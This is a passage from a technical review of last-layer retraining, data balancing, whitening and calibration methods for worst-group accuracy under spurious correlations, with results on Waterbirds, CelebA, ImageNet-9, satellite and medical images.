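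The target set and the selection set must be separate. When Qiao and colleagues used the same CelebA images for both, the weights overfitted to those images, and validation worst-group accuracy no longer predicted test worst-group accuracy well. GSR therefore needs enough group labels for two sets, even though it fits no parameters directly on either.

### Unequal shares when minority examples are expensive

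Even where equal group shares are optimal, they may be unnecessary because other mixes can perform almost as well. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, from November 2026, calculates accuracy across all possible mixes of four groups in a Gaussian model with one core and one spurious feature. Its main measure is adjusted accuracy, the average of the four group accuracies. When both features are moderately informative, equal shares give 92.1%. A tenth of the 117,649 mixes examined reach at least 91.8%, including some that are far from equal.

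No mix of groups does better than equal shares in this model. The test groups are equally common, so the spurious attribute carries no information about the label, and the best classifier uses only the core feature. The calculation shows that performance changes little near equal shares, so a practitioner can depart from them somewhat.

In experiments that trained whole networks, some mixes did slightly better than equal shares. On synthetic variants of Waterbirds, the best tenth of 343 mixes had an adjusted accuracy between 95.9% and 96.6%, compared with 95.3% for equal shares. Each score came from a single run, so picking the highest scores favors lucky runs. When the researchers repeated the top mixes with three random seeds, the averages ranged from 95.4% to 96.5%.

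The study's more practical result is a method for choosing which examples to collect next. It differentiates the predicted adjusted accuracy with respect to the group shares and changes the mix in the direction of steepest increase. This direction can differ from the one toward equal shares, particularly when one class is much rarer than the other. From three skewed starting mixes on each of four datasets, 15 steps in the calculated direction gave a worst-group accuracy 1.4 to 12.2 points higher than 15 steps toward equal shares. The researchers chose starting mixes where their model predicted a large difference, so the typical advantage is probably smaller.

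A resampling experiment illustrates what strict equality can cost. The original data had 9,000 synthetic Waterbirds images but only 28 in the smallest group.

| Data | Group sizes | Total images | Adjusted accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 1,124 / 28 / 6,404 / 1,444 | 9,000 | 76.6% | 37.6% |
| Equal subsample | 28 / 28 / 28 / 28 | 112 | 77.7% | 83.7% |
| Unequal subsample | 190 / 28 / 209 / 27 | 454 | 90.1% | 84.8% |

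The unequal subsample keeps four times as many images as the equal one and has slightly higher worst-group accuracy. But the equal subsample's reported worst-group accuracy is higher than its average over groups, which is impossible, so at least one of those scores is wrong. The subsamples also differ in size as well as group shares, so the comparison is evidence for keeping more data rather than for any particular ratio.

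For last-layer retraining, the study did hold the total fixed. It changed the group composition of the refitting data in DFR, SELF, GSR and AFR to the calculated unequal shares and left the rest of each method unchanged. On Waterbirds and CelebA, WGA was maintained for DFR and SELF, and maintained or improved for GSR and AFR. The original methods' standard deviations on CelebA are between 1.3 and 2.6 points, so the experiment could have missed a small loss or gain. The results support relaxing exact balance when minority examples are expensive to collect, but they don't show that unequal shares make DFR more accurate.

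Setting AFR's composition this way also requires group labels for the refitting data, although AFR normally works without such labels. Calculating the direction requires them too, because the method estimates how informative each feature is from an ERM network's accuracy on each group.

### Whitening the embeddings instead of changing the shares

All these methods change how much each example counts. Whitening instead removes the L2 penalty's bias toward high-variance directions, described earlier, and needs no group labels.

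In September 2026, Holstege and colleagues tested whitening with class-balanced logistic regression on skewed training data. On Waterbirds, whitening gave a WGA 13.5 points higher than unprocessed embeddings and 23.6 points higher than standardization, so standardization alone lowered WGA by about ten points. Whitening also improved WGA significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, where negation words may not correspond to high-variance directions. With a more recent vision transformer, whitening and standardization did about equally well on CelebA.

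To check the explanation, Holstege and colleagues measured how far each classifier relied on high-variance directions, using the Rayleigh quotient

$$\frac{w^\top \hat\Sigma\, w}{w^\top w},$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the original embeddings and $w$ the classifier's weights on them. The quotient is largest when $w$ points along the direction of greatest variance. It was high without preprocessing, lower with standardization and much lower with whitening.

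Whitening cannot always replace balancing. Holstege and colleagues analyze a maximum-margin classifier on simulated data with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than examples. After whitening, the classifier's weights on the core and spurious features approach those of ordinary least squares fitted to these two features alone. Least squares relies almost entirely on the core feature in this simulation because both features are very precise and the attribute agrees with the label in 90% of examples. The limiting weights are about 0.97 on the core feature and 0.004 on the spurious feature, whose values are five times as large.

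In the earlier two-feature example, however, the core feature is much noisier, and least squares gives the spurious feature 3.21 times the weight of the core one. Whitening would leave that ratio unchanged because it removes only a preference that comes from the scale of the features. Balancing removes the correlation that makes the spurious feature useful.

Whitening also requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix. When the number of features is close to the number of examples, some directions appear to have almost no variance, and whitening greatly magnifies their noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the estimated variances to reduce this error. A small group-balanced subsample makes the covariance even harder to estimate.

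The Rayleigh quotients also suggest why whitening before DFR helped only on Waterbirds. On CelebA and MultiNLI, DFR's classifiers already relied much less on high-variance directions than the ERM classifiers did, so whitening had little left to correct.

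## Whether the gains hold on medical, satellite and other data

Outside the four standard benchmarks, the groups may be defined differently, one of them may be empty, or the data used to retrain the last layer may differ from the training data in more than group balance. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) can then improve for reasons other than reduced reliance on a spurious attribute.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

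Kirichenko and colleagues used ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes and 45,000 training images, to test how much models rely on backgrounds. An edited version places each object on a randomly chosen background, so the background carries no information about the class. This avoids labeling backgrounds but requires cutting out the objects.

The feature extractor was a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A new last layer fitted on the unedited images scored 92% on objects against a black background but only 86% on shuffled backgrounds. The features could identify most objects, but a misleading background still caused errors. Refitting on shuffled images significantly raised accuracy on shuffled and black backgrounds. It also raised accuracy on backgrounds taken from paintings, although the refitting data included none of these. When half the refitting images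 were unedited, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only slightly. Some loss is expected because the background helps predict the class in those photographs.

Reliance on texture was harder to correct. The table extends the earlier comparison between last-layer refitting and full retraining to mixtures of stylized and ordinary images, and to two more test sets, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of objects) and ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs). Shape bias is the share of images with conflicting shape and texture cues that the network classifies by shape.

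| Training of the network | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary images | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Ordinary, last layer refitted on stylized | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Ordinary, last layer refitted on both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network on stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Whole network on both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

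Refitting the last layer on stylized images alone raises shape bias by 12.6 points but lowers ImageNet accuracy by 10.9 points. This is a much worse trade-off than full retraining, which raises shape bias by 60 points and lowers accuracy by 15.7. Data were abundant, so the small gain in shape bias must be due mainly to the features, which a linear layer cannot turn into a shape-based classifier.

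Refitting the last layer on both kinds of image works better. It raises shape bias by 9.2 points, compared with 13.3 for full training on both, at almost the same ImageNet accuracy. On corrupted photographs, however, it gains only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for full training, so most of that robustness requires different features.

### Satellite images from later years

WILDS-FMOW contains satellite images of 62 types of building or land use. Izmailov and colleagues define its groups by region alone, so WGA is the accuracy in the region where the network does worst. Europe supplies 45% of the training images, and Africa and Oceania about 2% each. The aim is to do well in the underrepresented regions, and the network can do that without ignoring which region an image comes from.

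The smallest region has 693 validation images, so a subset balanced across the five regions has 3,465 images, or about 11 per region and class. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 before and after refitting the last layer on such subsets.

| Training of the network | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 31.4% | 41.6% |
| Regions sampled equally often | 31.2% | 41.1% |
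| Group DRO | 33.1% | 42.5% |

The gain is nine to ten points in every row, and it probably comes more from adapting the last layer to recent images than from better balance. The training images date from before 2016, while the validation images used for refitting and the test images date from 2016 or later. Izmailov and colleagues give this explanation for why refitting beat group DRO here, which it did not do on the other datasets. Balancing the regions during training hardly changed WGA (first column), which supports their explanation. A refit on recent images with the original regional mix would show how much balance adds.

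The best result, 50.6%, came from a ConvNeXt Small network pretrained on ImageNet-22k. It exceeded the top score in the benchmark's public ranking at the time, 47.6%, but standard entries in that ranking do not train on the validation set. The choice of network added about as much as refitting did. Training with MixUp, which blends pairs of images, lowered WGA after refitting to 30%, from 42% without augmentation.

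### Chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung

Izmailov and colleagues also tried to improve the detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in the X-ray dataset CXR-14. Many of the positive images show a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition. A network that relies on the drain finds patients who already have a diagnosis and may miss those who still need one.

The validation set has 300 positive images with a drain, 204 without, and 10,714 negative images. Because positive images are so rare, the metric is AUROC, computed separately for positive images with and without a drain. The score is the lower of the two values. Refitting raised it from 68.8% to 71.6% for an ERM network, and from 71.3% to 72.5% for a network trained with balanced classes. Balancing the classes during training achieved almost as much as refitting the ERM network. Across 40 networks, refitting often improved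 the score only slightly, and its effect was less consistent than on the other datasets.

Izmailov and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, they knew of no negative images with a drain, so one of the four groups is empty and group balancing is impossible. Second, because that group is empty, relying on the drain does not necessarily harm any group in the test. The goal is to recognize patients without a drain, which is different from making the network ignore drains. A logistic regression on all the validation data, without any balancing, worked best, so the result tests last-layer retraining but not deep feature reweighting (DFR) itself. The test also cannot reveal false alarms in recovered patients who still have a drain.

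### Pneumonia images from two sources

Refitting the last layer changed the results far more when Qiu and colleagues combined pneumonia X-rays from two collections, CheXpert and NIH. The spurious attribute is the image's source, which can be identified from machine-specific marks. Mean accuracy again reflects the mix of groups in the training data.

| Method | WGA | Mean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
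| ERM | 4.4% | 95.3% |
| JTT | 52.3% | 64.2% |
| AFR | 56.0% | 70.1% |
| DFR | 59.8% | 64.2% |

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) raises worst-group accuracy by 55 points but makes more than seven times as many errors as empirical risk minimization (ERM) on the training mix of groups. On Waterbirds, it makes only three times as many. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) loses less mean accuracy than DFR, although its mean accuracy has a standard deviation of six points.

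The trade is better than the large drop in mean accuracy implies. ERM's WGA of 4.4% suggests that much of its 95.3% mean accuracy comes from recognizing the source of the image. This doesn't help a doctor, who already knows which hospital took the image. The source is the same for all patients of one hospital, so a useful classifier has to tell the sick from the healthy by something else.

The refitted network does this only slightly better than chance. Its mean accuracy and WGA are close together, at 64.2% and 59.8%, while guessing between two classes gives 50%. DFR is therefore a better test of what the network can recognize about pneumonia, but neither classifier is good enough for diagnosis. The sensible next step is to look for better features or data.

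A rough calculation shows when DFR would at least make fewer mistakes. Suppose ERM is right on every image where the source agrees with the label and on 4.4% of the others, while DFR is right on 64.2% and 59.8%. If a share $m$ of new images break the correlation, the two make equally many errors when

$$1 - 0.956\,m = 0.642 - 0.044\,m,$$

which gives $m \approx 0.39$. DFR would come out ahead only if the source misled ERM on about two images in five. How far the training data are from that point is unclear. The group sizes in the paper imply pneumonia rates of 9.5% and 8.9% in the two sources, a difference too small to explain why ERM fails, so the listed sizes are probably wrong.

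Counting errors also treats a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad. A clinic would need the accuracy on each group to judge the trade-off, as it would with the skin-lesion classifier described earlier, which missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms.

AFR did much less harm on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes for which Qiu and colleagues labeled no spurious attribute. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.1% on one test set and fell from 90.1% to 88.9% on the other.

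### Minority groups of eight images

In medicine there may be too few images to set any aside for refitting. Delzer and Bender studied this situation on five datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | brightness of a small square | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | smiling or not | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | blond or not | gender |
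| Camelyon17 | cancer or healthy tissue | color cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | maturity of an ovarian follicle | size of the follicle |

The first four datasets were each cut to 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version of each, the attribute agrees with the label in 98% of images, so each of the two minority groups has eight training images and two validation images. The asymmetric version has only one such group. The Follicles dataset kept its natural mix of groups, with 93 training images in the smallest.

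Every method started from the same ERM network, a ResNet-18 without pretraining, and had no additional data. DFR therefore reused training images, eight from each group, or 93 on Follicles. This version also continued from the old last layer and did not penalize the weights. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that reusing the training images probably made DFR less effective.

Group DRO fine-tuned the whole network. The other three methods use explanations of the network's decisions. P-ClArC finds and removes a direction in the network's activations that tracks the spurious attribute, while RR-ClArC penalizes sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then identifies the altered images whose true class has not changed, and CFKD adds them to the training data. The table gives WGA in percent for the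 setting with true group labels, which CFKD does not need.

| Dataset | ERM | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
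| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

DFR hardly changed WGA on symmetric Squares, asymmetric Smiling or either version of Blond. Delzer and Bender chose their models by the average of the four group accuracies, which also ranks the methods more clearly. On that measure, the average gain over ERM across the nine rows was 4.2 points for DFR, 6.6 for group DRO, 10.6 for P-ClArC, 14.3 for RR-ClArC and 19.4 for CFKD. DFR had the highest WGA on Follicles, where it had the most data, but that test set has only about 150 images, so one or two of them could account for its lead.

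Among other explanations for DFR's failures, Delzer and Bender suggest that eight images cannot represent a group as varied as blond men. They add that in most cases the network already classified all 32 refitting images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On Follicles, where DFR worked, the network's initial accuracy on the refitting images was only 81.6%.

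They also suggest that the last layer may be the wrong layer to retrain on Squares, because earlier layers may separate such simple features better. The CFKD result is evidence against this. In these experiments CFKD also fine-tuned only the last layer, starting from the same network, and reached 88.3% on symmetric Squares, where DFR reached 4.8%. The features were therefore good enough, but DFR lacked suitable refitting data. CFKD had far more of it, with up to four altered versions of every training and validation image. Its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. Because CFKD had so much extra information, the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of new minority examples than for the merits of explanations.

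### Inferred group labels

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with group labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters images by the regions the network relies on. SpRAy gave usable labels in only five of the nine cases, and almost all of those required someone to inspect the clusters by hand. It failed on both versions of CelebA Blond, where it tended to group the photographs by background color instead of gender. The next table gives WGA in percent.

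| Dataset | DFR, true labels | DFR, inferred | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, inferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squares, symmetric | 4.8 | 5.0 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 50.0 | 45.2 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 34.1 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 60.5 | 57.5 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Follicles | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

DFR lost about 15 points on Smiling, where SpRAy assigned 30 images to one minority group and only six of them belonged there. On the same dataset, group DRO gained 36 points from the worse labels, almost certainly by luck. With two validation images per minority group, choosing the best model is close to random, so single scores in either table deserve little weight. DFR's average gain over the nine cases, which was the smallest of the five methods, is better evidence.

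### Accuracy and coverage of the worst group

WGA measures how often a classifier's single best guess is right. In some applications it matters more whether the classifier's stated uncertainty is reliable. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* examines this on Waterbirds and CelebA with prediction sets, which contain every label that the classifier cannot rule out. A simple version gives each label the score $s(x,y) = 1 - \hat p(y \mid x)$ and returns

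$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\},$$

where the threshold $\hat q$ is set on separate calibration data so that the sets contain the true label 90% of the time. The study's main score adds up the probabilities from the most likely label downward, but the threshold works the same way.

A coverage of 90% overall guarantees nothing for a small group. Let $\pi$ be the worst group's share of the calibration data, $F_w$ its coverage and $F_r$ the coverage of everyone else. The threshold makes $\pi F_w + (1-\pi)F_r = 0.9$, so the worst group falls short by

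$$0.9 - F_w = (1-\pi)(F_r - F_w).$$

With CLIP features and an ERM last layer on Waterbirds, the worst group makes up 2.5% of the calibration data and has a coverage of 50.9%, 39 points below the 90% target. By this equation, the other groups have a coverage of about 91%, one point above the target.

The study compares training a more robust last layer with keeping the ERM layer and setting a separate threshold for each group. The table gives results for both on Waterbirds, with DFR's worst-group accuracy in the last column. The ERM and DFR figures come from runs with different numbers of random seeds.

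| Features | Coverage, ERM, one threshold | Coverage, ERM, group thresholds | Coverage, DFR, one threshold | WGA, DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 94.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 87.7% |

The title overstates the advantage of calibration over DFR, which is at most 1.8 points on this dataset. As the paper acknowledges, separate group thresholds reach the target largely by construction, because each is chosen to give its own group 90% coverage. But they also reduce the variation in worst-group coverage across the study's five training methods, from up to 35.8 points with one threshold to no more than 2.4.

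WGA is therefore an incomplete measure of reliability. DFR's WGA differs by almost 14 points between the ResNet-50 and DINOv2 features, but its worst-group coverage differs by only 1.2 points. Good coverage doesn't make up for poor accuracy, however, because a classifier can achieve it by often returning both labels, which is useless when there are only two classes. On CLIP features, group thresholds raised the average size of the ERM classifier's worst-group sets from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, while the best robust method achieved similar coverage with an average of 1.16.

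WGA remains a reasonable guide when all groups share one threshold. In seven of eight combinations of features and dataset, the coverage shortfall of the method with the highest WGA was not significantly larger than the smallest among the methods. The exception was ResNet-50 on CelebA, where DFR had the highest WGA but fell 2.2 points short of the coverage target, compared with 0.8 points for last-layer group DRO.

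Unlike DFR, group thresholds also require the spurious attribute of every new input. Predicting the attribute from the embedding kept coverage within two points in 30 of 34 cases, but on CelebA this means inferring a person's gender. Both remedies were tested only on new mixtures of the same groups. A new hospital or a later year can also change the images within each group, and either a fixed threshold or a refitted last layer may then fail.
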